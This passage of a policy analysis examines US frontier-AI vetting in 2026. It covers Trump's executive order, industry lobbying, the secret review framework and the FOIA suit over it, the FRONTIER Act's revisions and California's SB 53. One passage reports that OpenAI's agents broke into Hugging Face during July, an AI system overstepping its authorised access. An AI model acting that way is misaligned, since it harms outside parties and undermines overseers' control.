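On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

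David Sacks had called Trump that morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March and now co-chaired the president's technology advisory committee. Kahn reports that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and indicated he would not oppose it. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

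The roles of Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are less clear. Axios reported that both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the two men and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk replied that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. No public record settles when the calls took place.

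Wiles, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then tried to revive the order. Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Several executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share a model 90 days before its release. But WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at some of the largest firms warned the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and he signed it the next day.

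Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. Only two changes stand out in the signed text in the Federal Register. Trump cut the window from 90 days to 30, while some companies had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies the same two changes.

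The leaked May draft already contained the ban on mandatory licensing, word for word, so Trump cancelled an order that included the protection its opponents wanted. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the ban to Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council. They may well have asked for it, but it was not added after the May draft.

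Sacks described another concession in a post on X, writing that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, and not to minor updates. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes the post, in which he also called the shorter window "a game changer". The signed order does not mention step changes and leaves the threshold to the NSA Director. If officials follow the understanding Sacks described, it could exempt more releases than any clause in the order, but a company that was not told about it could not rely on it.

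### The briefing of 4 August

The order required officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". CNN reported on 4 August that major AI companies had worked closely with the White House on the order and the framework. The same day, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details and would learn them at a briefing that afternoon.

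Both reports can be true, because a company can advise on a document without seeing the final version. CNN's sources described great uncertainty about the details, including how officials would define a frontier model and whether the framework would cover open-weight models. People at the companies told CNN that the administration had not named anyone to lead its contacts with them. On this evidence, companies contributed to the framework, but officials controlled the final text.

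Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among the companies at the briefing. CNN adds Google. xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on these lists, but they are incomplete. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Both accounts can be true if a few small companies attended and most did not.

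Officials chose not to publish the framework, so an invitation to the briefing was valuable. Suppose they briefed Larkfield but not Pinmoor, a start-up whose new model is unusually good at hacking. Larkfield could estimate whether Heron will qualify and give officials access early enough to keep its launch date of 1 March. Pinmoor might find out in February that the NSA wants to see its model. It would then have to delay its launch or refuse without knowing what the consequences might be.

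The government also loses when companies miss the briefing. Semafor reports that some in the industry fear these companies will not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Officials would then see most of the models from companies they already know and few from the others. This matters less for open-source developers if the framework exempts open-weight models, as Politico's sources say it does, but developers that have not read the exemption cannot be sure it applies to them.

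### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's bill

According to Semafor, OpenAI was pushing for state regulation in May with the White House's approval, despite an earlier order threatening states that passed unwelcome AI laws. OpenAI then turned to Congress with a federal proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. The company announced the proposal the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week.

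The blueprint calls its method "reverse federalism". States try out rules for frontier models, Congress adopts the common parts nationally, and federal law then stops states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging consensus. To the extent that its lobbying influenced these laws, OpenAI was asking Congress to adopt a consensus it had helped to create.

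Some of OpenAI's requests would add to its own duties. It would have to publish CAISI's findings about a new model and explain how it responded to them. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine its most capable internal models and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would take on the mandatory evaluations only once it had enough staff and expertise.

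Khan, who examined the blueprint clause by clause, considers its transparency and whistleblower rules close to ready for legislation, because existing laws and company reports offer templates. She objects more strongly to the timing, because Congress could displace the state laws with one vote, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. If Congress acted first, the state rules would disappear before a federal system was ready to replace them.

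In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes an early reader who found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had anticipated some criticism by writing that policymakers, industry and technical experts would refine the details together. Its later call for shared safety bars partly answers the reader's objection, though OpenAI has not turned that call into a legal rule.

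Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. In it, the company asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

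Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which Politico published in October. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* said the bill represented the June proposals, which the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since then. Anthropic would not say how many people had received the bill or how they had responded.

The bill is narrower than the framework in at least one respect. In June Anthropic listed four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated AI development. The bill's power to stop a model covers only the first three.

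Sacks thought the bill would cover too many companies, while the safety advocate Nathan Calvin thought it would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. They were discussing different clauses and both could be right, so criticism from both sides does not show that the bill is balanced. Anthropic has defended the power to stop a dangerous model but promised to rewrite the clause on state laws.

The table compares the two companies' proposals with the FRONTIER Act. "More" and "less" describe the burden on the company that wrote the proposal, relative to the Act.

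| Subject | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework and draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Unclear: "the most capable" models, with no figure | More: above 10^25 operations, for developers over a revenue or spending limit |
| Government test before release | None | More: CAISI evaluates each model once it has the capacity | About the same: private evaluators do the testing |
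| Outside examiners | Yearly auditor; licensed IVO for the largest developers | About the same: yearly auditor and CAISI-certified assessors | Less: evaluators register but need no licence |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Less: none | Less: Commerce must first persuade a judge |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Not a separate catastrophic risk | More: developers share measurements with CAISI | More: a listed risk in June, but no ground for a stop order |
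| State frontier laws | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports | About the same: overrides laws on the same risks | Unclear: Anthropic has promised new wording |

In some areas, both companies would accept more scrutiny than the Act requires, but they would give the government less power to keep a model off the market. A company might propose this because it distrusts political control over releases or wants to protect its launch dates. The texts alone cannot show which motive matters more.

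### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Nvidia spent $1.25 million and Oracle $2 million. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives first-quarter figures of $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI spent nearly $6 million over the six months, more than half of what Congress gave CAISI for the fiscal year.

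Older technology companies have larger lobbying operations. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

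These totals cover lobbying on much more than vetting. In the second quarter Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards and other subjects, and met lawmakers from both chambers and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls had shut down its main product that June, so it would have had reason to lobby on them regardless of its views on vetting. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, since the call Sacks made to stop the May order cost him almost nothing.

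Companies also spend money on elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Freifeld and colleagues reported in May that Anthropic helps fund a network of super PACs that the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson helps run. They also describe technology executives as some of Trump's largest donors. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) puts the money behind the wider fight over AI rules in the hundreds of millions of dollars, well above any one developer's reported lobbying spending. This money is harder to connect to a particular rule because a donor can support a candidate for many reasons.

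### What would show regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the firms it regulates above those of the public. It can happen without bribery. Officials may come to see problems as the industry does because they hear mostly from the industry or hope to work in it.

Evidence of capture is strong only if it would be much less likely without capture. In terms of odds:

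odds of capture after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if captured) / P(evidence if not captured)

Meetings between a regulator and AI companies are very weak evidence of regulatory capture. Almost any government that wanted to test frontier models would have to talk to their developers. If 95 per cent of captured regulators and 90 per cent of other regulators held such meetings, learning that a regulator had held one would raise the odds of capture by only about 6 per cent.

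A change that a company requested and benefits from is better evidence of capture. Suppose, to use invented figures, that captured regulators granted 80 per cent of such requests and other regulators granted 40 per cent. Each granted request would then double the odds that a regulator is captured, and each refusal would cut those odds to a third (20 per cent divided by 60 per cent). An observer who counted only the granted requests would therefore find capture almost everywhere. Real requests differ in importance, but any fair test has to count refusals as well.

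The cut from 90 days to 30 is the clearest concession to companies in the June order. They had asked for a shorter window and got most of the reduction they wanted. Officials gave no public reason for choosing 30 days. According to WIRED, Trump approved the order because enough of the industry would accept it.

There was also a good public reason to shorten the window: an agency would have fewer reviews to run at once. At 30 models a year, it would have an average of 7.4 reviews under way with a 90-day window, three times as many as with a 30-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, doubted that CAISI could review every model waiting in a 90-day window. An official acting in the public interest might have chosen 30 days without hearing from any company, although tests for unexpected abilities can take longer than that.

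Industry advocates did not get the leading role they wanted for CAISI, and the companies that helped with the framework had to wait for a briefing to learn what it contained. The administration also used export controls against Anthropic ten days after signing the order, which is hard to explain if the government was serving the industry as a whole. The evidence shows that companies and their allies influenced one important number, but not that they controlled the policy.

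Officials could, however, favour one company over another. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, warned in June that the administration might use its partnerships to push companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. A company with close ties to the White House could avoid that pressure, while a rival without them could not. One sign of such favouritism would be different treatment of models with similar test results.

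The same approach gives mixed results for the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state frontier laws, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as those the Act is intended to override. But OpenAI also opposed giving officials the power to block a release, and the Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Anthropic wanted a power to block models, and the bill includes one, but the sponsors set the compute threshold ten times higher than Anthropic had proposed.

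The two companies may have had little influence even on the parts of the bill that match their proposals. Obernolte and Trahan released their original draft on 4 June, two days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint and six days before Anthropic's framework, so they had probably written most of it before either document appeared. Private meetings could have influenced the draft earlier, but there is no public record of what anyone requested. The idea of licensed verifiers came largely from Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI developers.

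Meta and xAI should face the same questions as OpenAI and Anthropic. If Zuckerberg or Musk did ask Trump to drop the May order, there is no written record of which clause they disliked or what they offered instead. A company that publishes its requests is easier to criticise than one that makes them by telephone, but it gives the public more to examine. Anthropic deserves only partial credit for openness, because outsiders first read its bill when Politico published it.

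### Whether companies should help write the rules

The best argument for involving companies is that nobody else knows enough about the systems. An official who has never prepared a model for release may not realise how much it changes in the final three months. Larkfield releases a model about every 61 days, so under a 90-day window it would have to hand over Heron's successor before Heron had reached its first trusted partners. The reviewers might spend weeks on a version that no customer would use, a problem Larkfield's engineers could explain in one meeting.

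A voluntary system also depends on companies agreeing to it. If officials had insisted on 90 days and several developers had declined to take part, the government would have had more time to review fewer models. This argument is weaker for a statute, because Congress can require companies to take part.

The argument against company involvement is that companies would help choose the risks, measures and exceptions in the rules. Khan considers OpenAI's definition of safety the most consequential choice in its blueprint. The definition covers catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which account for most of the continuing regulatory costs of a company that sells AI products. She accepts that there are good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes. But the definition also suits OpenAI, and a government that adopted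 the blueprint would be accepting that definition without much debate.

Exceptions can be just as important and harder to notice. OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents involving "deployed models". Read literally, that wording might not have covered the Hugging Face breach the following month, which involved an unreleased model. The proposal came first, so OpenAI was not trying to hide that incident, but an outsider with no stake in the wording might still have asked why the clause left out internal models.

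Anthropic's draft bill would not let the government stop a model because it was speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's own unreleased models are among the best at that research. Anthropic can reply that the danger of faster research is hard to define and that the bill already covers loss of control, the harm people fear most from it. That may be a good reason for the exception, but a company that benefits from an exception should not be the only one to judge whether it is justified.

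A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule burdens its rivals more. If a yearly audit costs $20 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 4 per cent for a start-up with $500 million. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. A large company's support for strict rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules serve the public. The size tiers in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's framework reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties.

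Governments can use what companies know without letting them settle these questions in private. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires notice and comment for every regulation under it. The Under Secretary would have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. If Larkfield asked for a shorter review, its competitors and critics could read and answer the request, and a court could later ask why the official had agreed. Khan faults OpenAI's blueprint for omitting this procedure.

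Notice and comment would not reveal what companies said before officials published a proposal, when changes are easiest to make. AI developers and advocacy groups have already given Senate staff feedback on an unpublished AI safety bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to Semafor. Officials and lawmakers could publish a list of their meetings with companies and advocacy groups, along with the written suggestions they received, with security details removed. Readers could then compare each company's requests with the final text. They can do this for the June order only because somebody leaked the draft.

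## How civil society takes part when the rules are secret

The White House has shown the framework for reviewing models under Executive Order 14409 only to selected companies. Civil society groups (advocacy groups, unions, charities and research institutes) therefore cannot criticise it clause by clause, as they can a bill that Congress publishes. Since August, they have put much of their effort into trying to get the text.

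### From CAISI's reports to the framework

The secrecy began before the framework existed. Within a week of announcing CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered the removal, according to a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the June order.

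CAISI published at least one more assessment after that, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the instruction may have exempted Chinese models. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised an early objection. In a letter of 26 June, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. Budd supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted CAISI to keep working openly beside it. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, so his request apparently failed.

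The White House also planned to withhold the framework itself. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would learn the details. The June order classifies the method for measuring hacking ability but neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. A White House official had told Axios on 3 August that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials still told the companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

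### What plausibly needs to stay secret

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Developers who knew the NSA's test tasks could train their models for those tasks. If officials published the flaws Heron found in hospital software, criminals could use them before the hospitals made repairs. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak would be equally useful to criminals.

This reasoning does not extend to everything a review framework would normally contain.

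| Information | Risk in publishing it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and exact scores | Developers could train for the test | The kinds of ability tested and a sample task |
| Unrepaired vulnerabilities | Attackers could exploit them | A summary once repairs are complete |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves could target the weakest partner to steal early access | The selection criteria and the number of partners |
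| Results of a review | Attackers could learn what a model is good for | The decision and main reasons, after release |
| Deadlines, steps and any appeal | None obvious | All of it |
| Legal authority | None obvious | All of it |

It is harder to decide whether to disclose partner names and results. A rural bank with early access to Heron might be easier to rob than Larkfield, which is a reason to withhold its name, but its competitors could still learn how to apply. Officials can avoid most of the problem with results by waiting to publish them until a model is on sale, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy.

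Secrecy can also harm security. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that people working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it, so their fixes may duplicate or conflict with federal requirements. The argument is mostly sound, although a company taking part in the review could share some of what it knows.

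### Two letters, a lawsuit and an index

In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. They accept that officials may have good reason to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and encourage regulatory capture, and that Congress needs to see the text while writing its own rules.

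The letter's main strength is its list of signatories. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists conservative-leaning groups, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, alongside consumer advocates such as Public Citizen. An administration that dismisses criticism from the left could not dismiss this letter for that reason. But the letter had no visible effect, and seven weeks later the government formally refused to disclose the framework's text.

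Democratic senators had written earlier. On 4 August, Mark Warner and four colleagues asked the administration about its "opaque" standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A Senate letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) the same month sensibly proposed that the administration give an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In October, two Democratic senators wrote again about industry's influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

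Officials can ignore a letter from senators in the minority. Once Democrats control Congress in January, their committees could subpoena the framework. The White House might resist by claiming executive privilege, but it would have to defend the secrecy in public.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of executive power, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued four agencies. Its complaint seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and how officials grant or refuse access, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group does not oppose vetting, and Allen (2026) writes on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models should go through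 rigorous safety tests.

Protect Democracy wanted the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, each under rules that outsiders cannot check. It asked the court to order a search by 15 September and disclosure by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). It also asked for a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories.

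On 30 October, the government produced an index of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government said it could not separate out any part for release. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether that was lawful.

The index nevertheless contains the most detailed official information about the framework so far. It lists the framework as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated between 25 June and 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release. Officials were therefore using their power over access regularly, sending one message every three days on average. The government also disclosed that it picks the partners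 from the companies' confidential customer lists. A water company that is not already a customer of Larkfield may therefore have little chance of early access to Heron, whatever the formal criteria.

The government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May for the framework's legal basis, but withheld that too. The draft includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. His argument is especially strong here because a legal interpretation would not help an attacker.

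The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework itself. The first covers national security secrets, but only if officials have properly classified them. An official treated the framework as unclassified in August, which is hard to reconcile with using this exemption. The official may have been wrong, parts of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the request arrived, which the rules allow under certain conditions. The second exemption protects internal advice. Protect Democracy can answer that a finished framework is policy rather than advice, and that officials have already shown it to companies. The third comes from a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

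A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether any could be released safely. But American judges usually defer to the government on national security, so the lawsuit may never produce the full text. Even a partial release that included the deadlines and selection criteria would give other groups something specific to criticise.

The administration has since opened its own channel for outside groups. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is due to report within 120 days, or around the start of February, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. All its named members are officials. Outside groups could still use it to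 raise concerns, but a meeting about a framework they have not read would be of limited use to them.

### Three versions of the FRONTIER Act

Congress gave civil society a more open way to take part. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the whole draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, with an address for comments. Tech Times reports that objections arrived within hours.

Most were about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Development meant everything a developer does before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office listed some of the California rules the draft would suspend, including one requiring developers to publish summaries of their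 training data.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after 40 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban. A second attempt to pass a ban, in a defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump issued an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money.

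The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called its position on the June draft a "hard no". It objected that workers would lose state protection against algorithmic firing, wage manipulation and surveillance. This objection fits the text poorly, because the draft preserved state labour law and laws on the use of AI. The concern is more plausible for a state rule requiring developers to test a hiring model for bias before selling it, because a court might treat that as regulating development.

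Safety groups objected instead to the draft's limits on state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause. Public Citizen objected that the draft did nothing about discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or harm to young people. A commission of House Democrats also opposed the draft.

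The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and Microsoft, supported it. The industry argues that companies cannot sensibly build one model under 50 sets of rules. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. About 94 per cent of the saving therefore depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few state laws on frontier safety would cost.

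The sponsors changed the text considerably before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Trahan outlined another revision on 19 November. The table lists the main changes alongside the public positions that came before them.

| Change | Who had wanted something similar | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| July: preemption covers only risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Unions, consumer and safety groups, and House Democrats, most of whom wanted to protect state laws | A cosponsor credits civil society with improving the bill, but names no clause |
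| July: only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months need a verifier; in June the line was $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller developers benefit | A cosponsor says the aim was to spare smaller innovators |
| July: the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model; in June, verifiers referred imminent dangers to the attorney general | Anthropic had asked for a power to block releases; OpenAI had opposed one | Timing only |
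| July: companies report critical incidents within 72 hours, instead of 15 days for most incidents | New York's law already used 72 hours | Similar wording only |
| November: stricter state laws survive | Carson's group, unions, consumer groups and state officials | Timing, and Democrats' election victory |

Scott Peters, the California Democrat and cosponsor who credited civil society, says in a release from Representative Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, that the bill improved thanks to "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". His statement is better evidence of their influence than timing is, but politicians also like to share credit with groups whose support they want. The higher size threshold probably helped some companies that no advocate was speaking for. A developer earning $1 billion a year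 would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft but not under the July bill.

The November change matches a public demand more clearly than any other new text does. Carson had complained of a ceiling, and Trahan's outline replaces it with "floor preemption", under which states can protect people more than the federal law does but not less. But Carson complained in June, and the July bill still overrode the state frontier laws. Trahan changed the clause 16 days after Democrats won the midterm elections, which meant she would need fewer Republican votes in the next Congress. The groups' arguments probably mattered more once the people who agreed with them had more votes, but nobody can tell from the public record how much the arguments and the election each contributed.

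A floor would change Larkfield's duties. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident remained 72 hours, while California allowed 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours for the most dangerous. Under a ceiling, Larkfield would have 72 hours to report any incident. A floor would keep that deadline for most incidents but shorten it to 24 hours for the most dangerous, because California's rule is stricter there. Companies would keep some of the patchwork they dislike and face lawsuits over which rule is "more protective" when two rules differ in kind, such as an audit in one state and a public report in another. Trahan has not yet released the full text, which will have to define "more protective".

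*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, another cosponsor of the bill, Suhas Subramanyam, sought new language on containing models during tests. Advocates had warned about loss of control for years, but they had lacked the concrete reason to reopen the text that this public incident gave him.

### How California rewrote its safety bill

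California's SB 53 went through an even longer public process, which began with the failure of SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In California, a bill's sponsors are groups that help develop it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three: Encode Justice (a youth group now called Encode), Economic Security California Action, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, to hire auditors every year, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

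Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

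The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version in June. It recommended transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and a role for outside evaluators, but did not endorse a particular bill. Li, one of the group's leaders, had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company. But her views were already public, and readers could compare the two versions of the report.

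Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports, in line with the experts' recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, joined by the Secure AI Project.

The sponsors made large concessions to get a law passed. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. For part of 2025, the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. The public versions of the bill show when it was removed but not why. Technology trade groups had opposed the bill, and Newsom had shown he was willing to veto one. Either could explain the concession.

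Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the earlier veto. Illinois soon included the audits in its own frontier law, and the June draft in Congress borrowed heavily from the state laws, as DLA Piper notes. Because the process was open, advocates in other states could see what California had dropped and try again. The groups asking for the White House framework have no earlier version to learn from except the leaked draft of the order.

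### Allies who want different rules

The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump agree that he should publish the framework, but they would probably disagree about what it should contain. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation commended the administration's reported plan to screen frontier models before release and called for more structured oversight than companies provide voluntarily. In August, Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Both groups signed the letter, though the first hoped to strengthen the review and the second to limit it. If the published framework included a 30-day hold with no appeal, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation might ask for a longer hold, while R Street might ask for a way out of it.

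The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that also signed the letter, shares Thierer's objection to licensing but stresses that Congress has not authorised it and that there is a risk Trump will use it to punish his enemies. A statute with clear standards could address much of this concern, but it would not satisfy a free-market institute that dislikes licensing whoever authorises it.

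Civil rights and consumer groups often want rules about harms that are already happening. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which signed the letter, is concerned with discrimination in housing and lending. A model could pass every test for hacking and pathogens and still help a landlord turn away black tenants. Safety groups worry that adding such subjects to a frontier bill would make it too broad to pass. Civil rights groups can reply that Congress may be unwilling to regulate AI further after passing a bill limited to catastrophes. The groups split over the June draft, with the Alliance for Secure AI welcoming its focus on catastrophe and Public Citizen considering that focus inadequate.

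Unions want a say over how employers use AI, which pre-deployment vetting barely addresses. None of the large union federations signed the September letter, although an association of voice actors did. Unions and safety groups worked together against federal preemption of state AI laws because both expected more from states than from Congress, but they have less reason to cooperate on the details of how a model's hacking ability is tested.

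The populist right also dislikes preemption. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, campaigned against the 2025 ban on state laws, as did social conservatives who wanted states to protect children from chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley has gone further than most safety groups, with a bill that would make government testing a condition of release. These conservatives distrust large technology companies, whereas Americans for Prosperity mainly distrusts regulators. The number of "conservative" groups on a letter is therefore a poor guide to how Republicans would vote on a particular rule.

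### Who pays for advocacy

Money can affect which of these positions are heard. Unions get most of their money from members' dues, and Public Citizen takes no corporate or government money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which led the September letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts donations from large technology companies. Americans for Prosperity belongs to the political network that the industrialists Charles and David Koch built. Trade groups such as CCIA represent the companies that pay them, and should not count as civil society when officials claim to have heard from outsiders.

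Safety groups depend heavily on a few rich donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded the Center for AI Safety and the Institute for Progress, whose estimates feature in the debate over CAISI's budget. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks have accused Anthropic and its allies of using fear to get rules that hurt smaller rivals. The shared donor makes this suspicion understandable, but a donor who simply feared AI disasters might also fund both a company and charities that claimed to prevent them.

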